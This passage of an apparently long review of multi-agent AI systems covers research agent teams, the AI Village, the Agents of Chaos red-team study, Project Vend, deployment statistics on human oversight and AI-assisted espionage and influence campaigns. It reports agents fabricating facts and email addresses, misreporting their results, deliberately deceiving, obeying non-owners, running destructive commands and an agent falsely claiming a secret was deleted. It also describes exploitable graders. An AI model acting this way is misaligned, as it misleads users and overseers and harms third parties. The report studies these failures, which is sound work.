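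A pair of agents, one analyst and one experimenter, also reached 0.9777, with almost no coordination needed. On a cold-start protein task, the pair scored 0.874 and the standard team of nine scored 0.670. A team of 14 did not score best on any of the three tasks tested.

The team reached about 0.978 after 34 experiments, while Autoresearch, which uses a single agent, took 65. But the single agent eventually got to 0.9773, slightly better than the team's best from the same starting point. Over half of the team's improvement in one run came from halving the batch, the amount of text the model processes between updates, so that the model could make about twice as many updates in five minutes. When six agents worked separately, five of them found this change. So finding the largest improvement didn't require a team, though sharing results would have saved four agents from repeating the work.

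In another comparison, the team and the single agent both started from a program that AutoScientists had already tuned. The team accepted seven results as improvements in 93 experiments, though one was only a new measurement of the starting program. The single agent accepted none in 100. This is better evidence that the team can keep finding improvements when a single agent is stuck, at least on a program the team had tuned.

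### CORAL: shared notes and automatic prompts

Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, gave their agents no separate roles. Up to four agents work at the same time, each on its own copy of a program, and share folders of past attempts, notes and reusable tools. A hidden grader scores each attempt. At set points, the scaffold interrupts an agent and adds a prompt:

| When | What the prompt asks for |
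|---|---|
| After each of the agent's attempts | A note on what worked, what was surprising and what to try next |
| After every ten attempts by the group | A summary of the shared notes, including contradictions and open questions |
| After five attempts without improvement | A fundamentally different approach, starting from the best program so far |

Agents can change how often the prompts arrive, but they can't delete the first two. The third gives advice, as a supervisor might on seeing someone stuck. People wrote the advice beforehand and the software controls when it is sent, so nobody has to watch the agents.

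Qu and colleagues did not test the system without these prompts. In the closest test, they stopped a single agent from writing notes and tools. Its best result on a task of speeding up a program for a simulated processor worsened from 1,350 cycles to 1,601, and it did somewhat worse on two other tasks. Notes therefore helped, but the agents' initial instructions already told them to write a note after every attempt, so the first prompt may have added little. The prompt to change direction, which was not tested separately, could matter more.

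On the processor task, four agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 1,103 cycles, compared with the previous best of 1,363. Just over a third of their attempts built on another agent's program, and these attempts produced two-thirds of the new records. The agents presumably chose promising programs to build on, so these figures don't prove that borrowing caused the success. However, four agents that shared their work beat the best of four separate agents on all three tasks where Qu and colleagues compared them. This is consistent with Park and colleagues' results on shared discoveries.

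The group made 596 attempts and the single agent made 56. Runs ended after two hours or 100 attempts without improvement. One agent's improvement presumably kept the run going for the whole group, so some of the gain may come from running longer.

### AiScientist: fixed jobs and shared files

AiScientist has the most conventional organization of the three. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a lead agent that calls on specialists to read a research paper, put the tasks in order, write the code or run experiments. The specialists coordinate through files. Rules specify which agents may read or write each file, and no agent may rewrite the logs of experiments and coding decisions. The lead agent sees short summaries and an index of the files, so it doesn't have to keep the whole project in its input.

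In the PaperBench test, agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. AiScientist scored 30.5% with Gemini 3 Flash and 33.7% with GLM-5, about ten points above the best simpler agent in each case. OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running on GPT-5.5, scored 29.5% at more than twice the cost. On MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 data-science contests, AiScientist would have earned medals in 18 (81.8%) on average. That was one more than the best rival with Gemini, and between three and four more with GLM-5.

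Without its file system, AiScientist scored 6.4 points lower on PaperBench and won seven fewer medals in the contests. Almost all of its entries were still valid, but fewer won silver or gold. This suggests that agents can build a first working version without good records but need them to keep improving it. The failed Fermat attempts fit this explanation, because the agents in them lost track of what they had finished.

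The value of giving agents fixed jobs is less clear. Even without the file system, AiScientist beat a simpler agent by 4.7 points on PaperBench, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that its hierarchy helps. But the two systems differed in other ways, and no test removed one specialist at a time, so the results don't show whether an individual specialist, such as a separate agent for setting priorities, helps.

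### Where people still choose and test

*The Virtual Lab*, by Swanson, Wu and colleagues (*Nature*, July 2025), describes a project in which agents did the design and people did the laboratory work. A researcher asked for nanobodies, small antibody fragments, that would bind to recent variants of the virus that causes Covid-19. A lead agent decided what expertise it needed and created agents such as an immunologist and a computational biologist, according to Stanford University (2025). The agents held meetings, with high-level feedback from a person, and used existing protein software to design 92 nanobodies.

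People then tested the designs in John Pak's laboratory, and two showed particular promise against new strains, according to Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job done quickly*. The laboratory work was a checkpoint because the agents could predict which designs would bind but could not test them. The feedback was also an intervention, so the result doesn't show what the agents would have designed alone.

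In Google's AI co-scientist, also from 2025, human review comes earlier. Its agents propose and rank hypotheses, and scientists choose which ones to test. Qu and colleagues group it with systems in which people assign the roles. An expert who recognizes the one good idea among twenty can make a system look very successful, so a good laboratory result is evidence about the expert and the agents together.

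Later systems connect agents to instruments. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (June 2026) announced AutoLabs, which translates a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot. R&D World reports that its developers tried 20 arrangements of agents ten times each, and describes the work as still a case study.

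In Cao, Zhang and colleagues' *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework*, a team of agents calibrated quantum bits as well as expert scientists did. According to the University of Oxford, some agents turned written instructions into code, others evaluated the data, and a central agent managed the procedure. Calibration is well suited to agents because it has a clear target and computers already control the equipment. Gaulin's *Closed-Loop Autonomous Materials Discovery System Advances Lab Innovation* describes MARS, a materials research system that combines several agents with robots to go from an initial design to an optimized material.

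Automated research doesn't always require a team. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks had a single model design and revise biology experiments for an automated laboratory, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

| System | Question | Hypotheses | Choice of what to test | Experiment | Analysis and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoScientists | People | Agents | Agents | Agents, on computers | Agents |
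| CORAL | People | Agents | Agents | Agents, on computers | Agents |
| AiScientist | People | The paper being reproduced, or agents | Agents | Agents, on computers | Agents |
| AI co-scientist | People | Agents | People | People | People, for laboratory results |
| Virtual Lab | People | Agents, with feedback | Agents, with feedback | Agents on computers, people in the laboratory | People, for laboratory results |
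| Oxford's quantum agents | People | People, through their instructions | Agents | Agents, through instruments | Agents |

### What a score measures

People chose the question in all six systems. In the benchmarks, they had also collected the data and decided how to score answers, two tasks that make up a large part of research. AutoScientists' percentile of 74.4 means that its models would rank well among the entries people had submitted for the same problems, but it doesn't measure whether agents could have found a problem worth solving.

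A high score may also fail to carry over to new data. Gao and colleagues checked this unusually well in one case. Their agents used one set of measurements to improve Kermut, a method for predicting how mutations affect proteins. The researchers then applied the new method, without further changes, to a collection of 217 sets. Its average rank correlation, which measures how well it puts mutations in order, rose from 0.657 to 0.700. But its average error in predicting the actual values also rose slightly, from 0.605 to 0.611, because the agents had optimized only the order. The higher error might not matter to a laboratory looking for the ten best mutations, but it would matter to one that needed to know the size of each effect.

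The five-minute training task is narrower. Halving the batch size helped because training time was so short, and might not help a model that trains for a month. The agents also used the same test text after every experiment, so some of their changes may suit that text in particular. AiScientist's longest demonstration has a similar weakness. In 23 hours and 74 cycles without human help, it raised its score for detecting insults from 0.903 to 0.982, but the score came from the validation data it used to guide its changes.

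The grader can also be wrong. Qu and colleagues found that one existing grader ignored any test case on which a program crashed, so a program could raise its average by crashing on the hard cases. Another gave points for invalid schedules. They fixed both before relying on the scores, but agents that make hundreds of attempts are likely to find such faults, and the resulting higher scores would look like progress.

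The importance of a result is even harder to measure. A slightly better hERG prediction matters if it changes which drugs a company develops, and no leaderboard tests that. Gao and colleagues say that experts should review their system's biomedical results and others should independently validate them before anyone acts on them. The nanobody experiments came closer to a practical result because they tested real molecules, but a molecule that binds to a virus in a laboratory is still far from being a treatment.

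## Long-running observations of agents with real tools

Automated research is easiest when every experiment returns a score, but most ordinary goals don't provide a score for each step. A program can count the money a team has raised for charity, for example, but it can't determine whether the email an agent is writing will bring in any more. Three projects gave agents such goals or duties, along with real email accounts, websites or money, and observed them for weeks or months.

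### The AI Village

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, has run the AI Village every weekday since April 2025. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and had grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day when Kozobarich, an outside observer, described it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026). Each agent has its own computer, email account and internet access, and the agents talk in a group chat. The organizers usually set a goal in a single message and leave the agents to divide the work. Each goal lasts one to three weeks.

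Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* explains how an agent keeps going for months. The agent works from screenshots of its computer. After every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts it to write down whatever it wants to keep, then starts a new session with only those notes and recent messages. When the notes get too long, the agent has to shorten them. The notes carry over from one goal to the next, but important facts can get lost. For example, an agent sometimes stops tweeting permanently because its notes no longer mention that it has a Twitter account.

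People have intervened less over time. For much of the period up to August 2025, any viewer could write in the group chat. By June 2026, the organizers typically sent one to four steering messages in a 20-hour week, besides the message that set the goal. By then, agents also needed approval before contacting anyone who hadn't written to them first, unless the recipient was another AI. The organizers added this rule because agents often overestimated how much strangers would value hearing from them.

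### Money for charity

The Village's first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible. In about 60 hours, the agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium, according to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*. One agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did most of the useful work. It set up the first donation page, sent a press release and tweeted regularly. The agents had divided the social media sites among themselves, but the one assigned to Reddit was suspended from the site for being a bot, and only Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept a campaign going.

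The agents duplicated one another's donation records and wrote many documents that nobody used, until the organizers urged them to do something else. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted a thank-you email to donors and made up an address to send it to, and a person had to point out that the address wasn't real. Viewers distracted the agents by asking for games and for mathematics lessons in Spanish. But viewers were also the main source of donations, so the total raised partly reflects how much people enjoyed watching.

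A year later, the organizers gave newer agents the same goal and a similar number of hours. The agents raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders from 17 donors. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the fall mainly to a smaller and less excited human audience. Viewers could no longer write in the chat, and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer a novelty. The agents also promoted the campaign mostly to other AI agents, who were unlikely to donate. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

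The newer agents did produce much more, including a 29-page campaign site, videos and two games. They also pursued the wrong target for a while. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, a summary written by a language model, reports that they celebrated beating the previous year's total, which they thought was $232 because they had found that amount on one page. An organizer had to tell them the real total was $1,984. The campaign was more independent than the first, but it still benefited from free human advice. One enthusiastic supporter tested the agents' pages, suggested making a game and told the GPT-5.4 agent that it could open a YouTube channel, which the agent had assumed was impossible.

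### Merchandise

In the summer of 2025, four agents competed to make the most profit selling printed merchandise through their own online shops. An organizer then checked their accounts and posted the results, which appear in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025).

| Agent's model | Orders | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
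| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 |

They took 44 orders and made a combined profit of $255 on revenue of $979. Tekofsky reports $200 in sales in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the organizers' review of the year, but that figure is much closer to the combined profit than to the revenue.

The agents' own figures were further off. The o3 agent believed it had no orders, and Opus 4 had misread the shop's interface. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, another summary by a language model, lists 40 orders for Opus 4 and none for o3. It also says that Gemini never put a product up for sale, although Gemini's account showed four orders. For a goal like this, the agents' reports and summaries based on them are no substitute for checking the accounts.

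According to the same summary, Opus 4 published more than 25 promotional articles. Some contained suspiciously exact claims about when customers ordered and mentioned a mysterious 38.5% discount. The o3 agent went through the checkout and published an article denying that the discount existed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent sales emails to an invented domain. Several agents spent hours reporting their own misclicks as software bugs.

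Viewers solved the CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) that had stopped the two Claude agents. After Opus 4 had struggled for over 75 minutes to open its shop, a viewer discovered that the shop's name was too long. Others told the agents that squirrel merchandise was booming, and two agents started designing some. The organizers closed the chat to viewers partway through the contest, but the customers were often viewers too, so the sales are weak evidence that the agents could have sold anything to people who had never heard of the project. Afterwards, customers pointed out that most of the T-shirts came in only one size.

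### People at an event

After the charity campaign, the agents chose as their next major goal to write an interactive story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* says o3 began the venue search with a made-up budget. In 26 days, the agents sent only eight emails to venues, and one venue they negotiated with cost $7,500. The organizers eventually asked them to give up the search and pick a park. In June 2025, 23 people came to the event in a San Francisco park.

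The o3 agent also invented a mailing list of 93 people. When it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover its contents, even though people repeatedly told them the list had never existed.

Other parts went better. The day before the event, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tweeted that it needed someone to run things on site, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered. She recalls getting an email 15 minutes later with the place, the time, her duties and an attendance estimate of 20 to 25, which proved accurate. The organizers supplied a person to stream the event.

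In June 2026, newer agents had five days to organize an event. More than 70 people signed up and 15 came, according to AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026), also a model-written summary. Schiavo, whom the organizers had assigned to help from the start, offered two venues, signed the rental agreement, and did the shopping and printing. The agents wrote the schedule, built interactive web pages for guests, and caught a mistake in the venue's address before it reached every flyer. They still duplicated work several times in one day, such as when two agents separately announced the same one-page guide for helpers.

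The agents had the most trouble during the event itself. One was condensing its notes when its cue came and took 69 seconds to respond, and another missed a cue. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, three agents confidently gave three different wrong answers.

Agents without bodies need people for physical work, but they also made mistakes that people had to deal with. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* recounts how agents assigned to get a park cleaned recruited 13 volunteers. The agents also published a wrong address for one of the parks, which would have sent people three miles away. An agent noticed the error on the second-to-last day of preparations.

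### Comparing one year with the next

The agents raised about a quarter as much money in 2026 as in 2025 and attracted fewer guests. Both the models and the conditions changed between the two years, so the lower totals don't necessarily mean that the agents got worse.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised for charity | $1,984 | $510 |
| Viewers in the chat during the charity goal | Yes | No |
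| Approval to contact strangers during the charity goal | Not needed | Needed from partway through |
| People at the event | 23 | 15 |
| Time from setting the goal to the event | 33 days | 5 days |
| Event venue | A public park, after a failed search | A rented venue, offered and booked by a person |

Tekofsky reasonably rejects the conclusion that the older models were better fundraisers, but the same differences also make it hard to measure improvement from the Village's results. If the 2026 agents had raised $5,000, a bigger audience might have explained that too. A team's membership can also change during a goal. The organizers replaced three of the four original models during the first charity campaign. Hours before the 2026 event, the team lost an agent running on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had suspended access to the model under a US export-control directive.

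Comparing agents that worked on the same goal at the same time avoids many of these problems. In Tekofsky's review of 2025, the agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 matches in a chess tournament, while the one running on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed eight. When the agents built a digital museum, Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits and Sonnet made eight. These figures are good evidence that the newer agent worked faster, but not that it worked better. The only checkmates in the tournament came from agents that let a chess program, Stockfish, choose their moves.

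The Village normally has only one agent per model, and each agent works from notes it wrote earlier. After Gemini 2.5 Pro had recorded many interface errors, it began treating each new misclick as another bug. A fresh copy of the same model might not have done so, and without one to compare, it's impossible to tell whether the behavior came from the model or its history.

The scaffold also affects performance. Early agents lost a lot of time clicking in the wrong place, and the organizers think they would have done better with text commands. A change in how agents operate a computer could therefore look like an improvement in planning. To check the scaffold's effect, the organizers added a second Opus 4.5 agent with a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Over four months, they noticed no major difference between the two agents. This makes it less likely that the Village's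 scaffold was limiting this particular model, but the organizers relied on general impressions, and a scaffold designed for one kind of task might still do much better.

### Whether the group helped

The organizers have also given some Village goals to a single agent, and Tekofsky reports that it typically did about as well as the whole Village. These experiments were few and the review gives no scores for them, but they are the closest thing to a control group for most of these goals. Their results are consistent with the controlled comparisons, in which teams gained most when they could recognize good work.

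Working as a group did help agents with one goal, a week-long competition to complete as many games as possible. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games and scored more than they would have alone. When the organizers repeated the goal without letting agents share information, each agent stayed with whatever game it had tried first. Agents could test a tip about a game by playing it, but they had no similar way to test whether the 93-person mailing list existed, and they searched for it for four days before accepting that it never had.

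False claims also reached people outside the Village. While promoting a poverty project and a game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most with invented claims about partnerships or how many people used their work. Only dozens reached anyone, because the agents had made up the other addresses. The organizers searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for deliberate deception and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to invent something and then did. That is under 0.1% of the summaries, but it doesn't measure how often agents said false things. In many other cases, such as o3's placeholder data, the agent had apparently forgotten that the information was made up.

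Even a correct count can make a failed project look successful. One achievement the review lists is that agents recruited 39 people for an experiment on how an AI's personality affects trust. They had needed 126, according to AI Digest's timeline of the project. The agents then discovered that they had never given participants the different conditions the experiment was supposed to compare, so the responses couldn't have answered the question however many people had taken part.

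Kozobarich traces some repeated work to the agents' notes. When an agent shortens its notes, it may keep a conclusion such as "I checked the document thoroughly" but drop the doubts attached to it. Agents also wrote guides and lists of lessons, then didn't read them and learned the same lessons again. They could search the Village's full history, but often didn't. They had to decide which notes to read and whether to believe them. In the August proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the shared record was more useful because Lean had checked each finished entry and the platform could show agents what remained to be done.

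### Agents of Chaos

Viewers occasionally misled the Village's agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks in February 2026 interacting with six agents and trying to mislead or break them. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. All used OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold for personal assistants, and each had an owner, its own virtual machine, an email account, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command and rewrite their own instructions.

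The agents mostly waited for people. The scaffold woke them every 30 minutes by default to look for things to do, and they could schedule their own jobs, but they rarely used either feature to pursue a goal. They usually asked for detailed instructions, even after an owner told them to act independently. People started most of the actions, so the study is better evidence of how agents respond to people than of how a team runs itself.

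In one case, a researcher who was not the owner of an agent called Ash asked it to keep a fictional password secret. Ash revealed that there was a secret, though not what it was, and the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. As the researcher kept pressing, it offered to reset the entire email account, asked twice for confirmation, and then announced that the reset was complete. In fact, it had disabled its email program and lost access to its mail, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Asking twice was sensible, but Ash asked the researcher rather than its owner, who stood to lose the mail.

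In many of the most serious failures, a person made a request that the agent should have refused. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and were vulnerable to impersonation. One attack led to a partial takeover of a system. Shapira and colleagues count at least ten significant security breaches.

Agents also passed unsafe practices to one another and shared libelous claims. These failures resemble the spread of the imaginary mailing list in the Village, but here a researcher may have supplied the first bad idea, so they don't show how often agents would mislead each other unprovoked. Some mistakes involved neither an attacker nor a second agent. One agent, told to check email and reply when appropriate, kept answering messages it had already answered. Its owner revised the instruction over several days and finally limited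 replies to unread mail.

The agents also behaved well at times. Some attacks failed, and the study's timeline marks four of its 16 cases as defensive. Agents handled routine email themselves and referred suspicious messages to their owners. But the cases can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the researchers chose them to illustrate what could happen and didn't record every attempt in a comparable way. They also don't show which model was safer, because the Kimi and Claude agents worked on separate servers with different owners.

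This method suits a search for security problems because one clear breach proves that a breach is possible. Shapira and colleagues made breaches easier by deliberately letting untrusted people message the agents directly, which OpenClaw's developers advise against. The results are a warning to anyone running agents in a similar way, but they don't show how often a well-secured assistant would fail.

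### A shop with a managing agent

In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude-based agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while staff of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, did physical work such as restocking. Claudius was the only agent in the first phase, in spring 2025, and it lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts and it sold some goods for less than they cost.

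The project's second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used more than one agent. A chief executive agent called Seymour Cash set targets for Claudius and approved or denied its requests to give customers special treatment. Another agent designed and sold merchandise. The business mostly stopped having weeks in which it lost money.

Anthropic thought the new manager, Cash, had helped less than strict procedures, such as making Claudius look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Discounts became rarer after Cash arrived, but Cash approved far more requests for leniency than it refused, and refunds and store credit increased. Cash also ran on Claude, so it may have been as inclined to please customers as the agent it was supervising.

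Between the two phases, Claudius also received newer models and better tools for tracking stock and customers. Any of these changes could have ended the losses without a chief executive. Running two similar shops for a few months with the same models, tools and procedures, but a chief executive in only one, would show whether the role was worth having.

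## Deployed systems: incidents, usage and human checkpoints

Project Vend and the AI Village were public experiments whose organizers wanted to see how agents fail. Companies that use agents for ordinary work want to avoid failures, so they usually give agents much less freedom. Evidence about this everyday use comes from developer surveys and usage records that companies publish. Evidence about criminal and covert use comes mostly from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned.

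### How far agents go before a person steps in

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 systems and surveyed 306 people who build agents for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Their main survey results cover 86 systems in regular use or in a pilot. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agents took before a person had to step in, 68% said no more than about ten, and 47% said fewer than five.

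With only 60 answers, chance could move the 68% by about 12 points either way. Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through their own networks and events, and their main results leave out projects that never reached a pilot. They advise against reading their figures as fixed rates for the whole industry.

The interviews help explain why the numbers are so low. In 16 of the 20 systems, people had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One of these systems helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is necessary and identifies risks, always in that order, and the agent decides only how to complete each part. Just one system could explore freely, and it ran in a sandbox with strict automatic checks on its work. Developers had given up some capability to make their agents more reliable.

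Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from the programming tool Claude Code to measure how long turns last. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, measured sessions with the same tool and found that the median was one minute and one in a thousand lasted longer than 94 minutes. Turns and sessions aren't directly comparable, but in both cases most are very short and a tiny fraction run for around an hour.

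Elapsed time is a rough measure of autonomy, since faster models and helpers working in parallel both shorten it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) instead examines who made the decisions. A language model read about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people and attributed each meaningful decision to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. A typical session had about four turns. Each request from the user led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

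Users who showed expert knowledge of their task got about 12 actions from each request, and novices got about five. How much an agent does alone therefore depends partly on who is instructing it. Anthropic counted only interactive sessions, so these figures exclude non-interactive use, which is probably the most autonomous kind. Anthropic says such use makes up a substantial share of activity.

### From approving to watching

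When Anthropic collected its data on autonomy, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action. Newer users turned off these requests in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used the tool about 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets these figures as a change in how people supervise, from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures fit that interpretation, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

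Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A language model classified the actions from limited context and sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved, so the true share with human involvement is probably below 73%. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. One likely reason is that approving hundreds of steps one by one is impractical.

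### How common teams are

None of these figures measures how many systems are teams. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 59% of the systems used more than one model, but only 22 respondents answered that question, and a system can use several models without being a team. For example, a voice assistant may combine a speech model with a language model, and one company kept an old model running because a newer one broke its existing workflows. About 8% of the systems mainly served other software, which might include other agents.

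In Claude Code, 5% of sessions were devoted mainly to testing code or to directing other agents and automated processes. That figure is hard to use because it combines two kinds of work and leaves out sessions in which helper agents played a smaller part. Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests from its customers' own systems, so it often can't tell whether they come from one agent or several.

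The most direct evidence comes from Reid and colleagues, who found that in mid-2026 organizations rarely linked agents by design outside coding. They spoke with a small group of industry representatives, so the finding describes those firms' practice and is not a measured rate. Even systems with several specialized agents often had only one working at a time. One agent would pass a customer's question to a specialist along with the entire conversation so far, which left little room for misunderstanding.

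Different employees' agents can affect one another through a shared document, calendar or codebase. Such agents form a multi-agent system under Reid and colleagues' definition, even if nobody planned one. Surveys in which developers report what they built may miss these connections.

### Where people place checkpoints

Some of the companies that Pan and colleagues interviewed let agents read important systems but not change them. One agent writes bug reports for engineers to review. Another recommends repairs to running services, and engineers carry them out. Agents that deal with customers often need a person's approval at critical steps.

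People also check agents' work after it is done. Of 31 survey respondents, 74% relied on people to judge whether the agents' output was correct. Some teams save reviewers' time by having a second model score each answer. They send an expert the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones, so that the expert can catch some of the wrong answers that the second model scored highly.

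A checkpoint works only if the person reviewing requests pays attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to run a command. Careful users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test attention, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software showed the tester one clearly dangerous command, which would not really run, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

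The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published these results to justify replacing most such requests with its own automatic check. But low stakes can't easily explain why the testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Part of the decline could be because people who click through requests quickly see more of them and are more likely to reach 50. Even so, the most plausible explanation for much of the decline is that testers began approving requests out of habit.

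Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Plans come up less often and give the user more to judge, so they may be a better place for a checkpoint. But users often reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how many serious mistakes they caught.

Reviewing the plan could matter even more with a team, because a bad division of the work affects every agent. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that most systems with a lead agent show people only the final answer or, at best, a simple list of steps. The paper's prototype displays the plan as a diagram, in which each box is one agent's task and arrows show which tasks need the results of others. Before or during the work, a person can correct one box or ask the model to redo part of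 the plan.

He and colleagues tested the prototype with 13 volunteers from one industrial research lab. Both versions let people edit the plan, but one offered more ways to do it. The test can therefore help designers choose editing tools, but it can't show whether people catch more mistakes by reviewing plans than by reviewing results.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used teams of Claude agents against roughly 30 companies and government agencies and succeeded in a handful of cases. People and agents divided the work as follows:

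| People | Agents |
|---|---|
| Chose the targets | Studied the targets' systems |
| Built the scaffold | Looked for weaknesses |
| Approved the move from studying a target to breaking in | Did most of the technical work of the intrusion |
| Approved further access with stolen credentials | Sorted stolen data by its likely value |
| Made the final decision on what data to take | Kept records of the work |

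Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. In a shorter summary, Anthropic says that people were needed at perhaps four to six critical decision points per campaign. The full report gives two examples. In one, the agents worked for one to four hours and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, the agents worked for two to six hours and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes.

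The share of work done by agents depends heavily on how work is measured. In these two examples, people accounted for between about 1% and 14% of the time, but a far larger share of the major decisions, such as whether to break in and what to steal. People who make those decisions are still running the operation, even if agents carry out the rest.

Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. Rapid requests are good evidence that software was sending them, but ordinary automated tools also work quickly. The first version of the summary said that the agents made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic later corrected to thousands in all, often several per second. Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude. Its records would not include planning, meetings and checks that took place elsewhere, so the human share could be larger than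 it estimated.

Some of that unseen work was probably checking the agents' claims. The agents often overstated what they had found and sometimes made things up. They reported credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic says the attackers had to validate all the results carefully, and calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The AI Village's agents also invented facts, but often nobody was checking their claims.

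Outside experts disagreed about how much had changed. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University called many parts of the account plausible but probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen described the operation as "a hybrid model" under human direction and said existing tools and scripts could achieve similar efficiency. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks themselves trivial but found it new and frightening that the AI largely organized the work.

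These views are compatible if the agents coordinated extensively within limits that people had set. Outsiders can't determine the exact percentage because Anthropic released little evidence. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who complained that the report gave defenders no technical signs of the attack to look for.

Newer cases follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic found that AI was carrying out large portions of cyberattacks and that people were often overseers rather than hands-on operators. An overseer may still choose every target, so this description, like the earlier one, does not establish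 how much the agents decided.

### Real influence operations

In the USC study and IO Factory, agents wrote every campaign post and nobody intervened during a run. The Russian and Iranian operations that OpenAI described in October 2026 depended much more on people. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators ran a front research center in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them.

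The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished under those names in about a dozen outlets. They also used AI to write social media comments, the part of their operation most like the simulated campaigns, but these seem to have attracted little attention. The operators did better by getting articles into outlets that already had readers, a method neither simulation included.

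According to an earlier OpenAI report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), such groups typically combine AI with older methods, such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), also earlier, describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community". The operators in this case and the Latin American one both used an organization that looked like a source of expertise.

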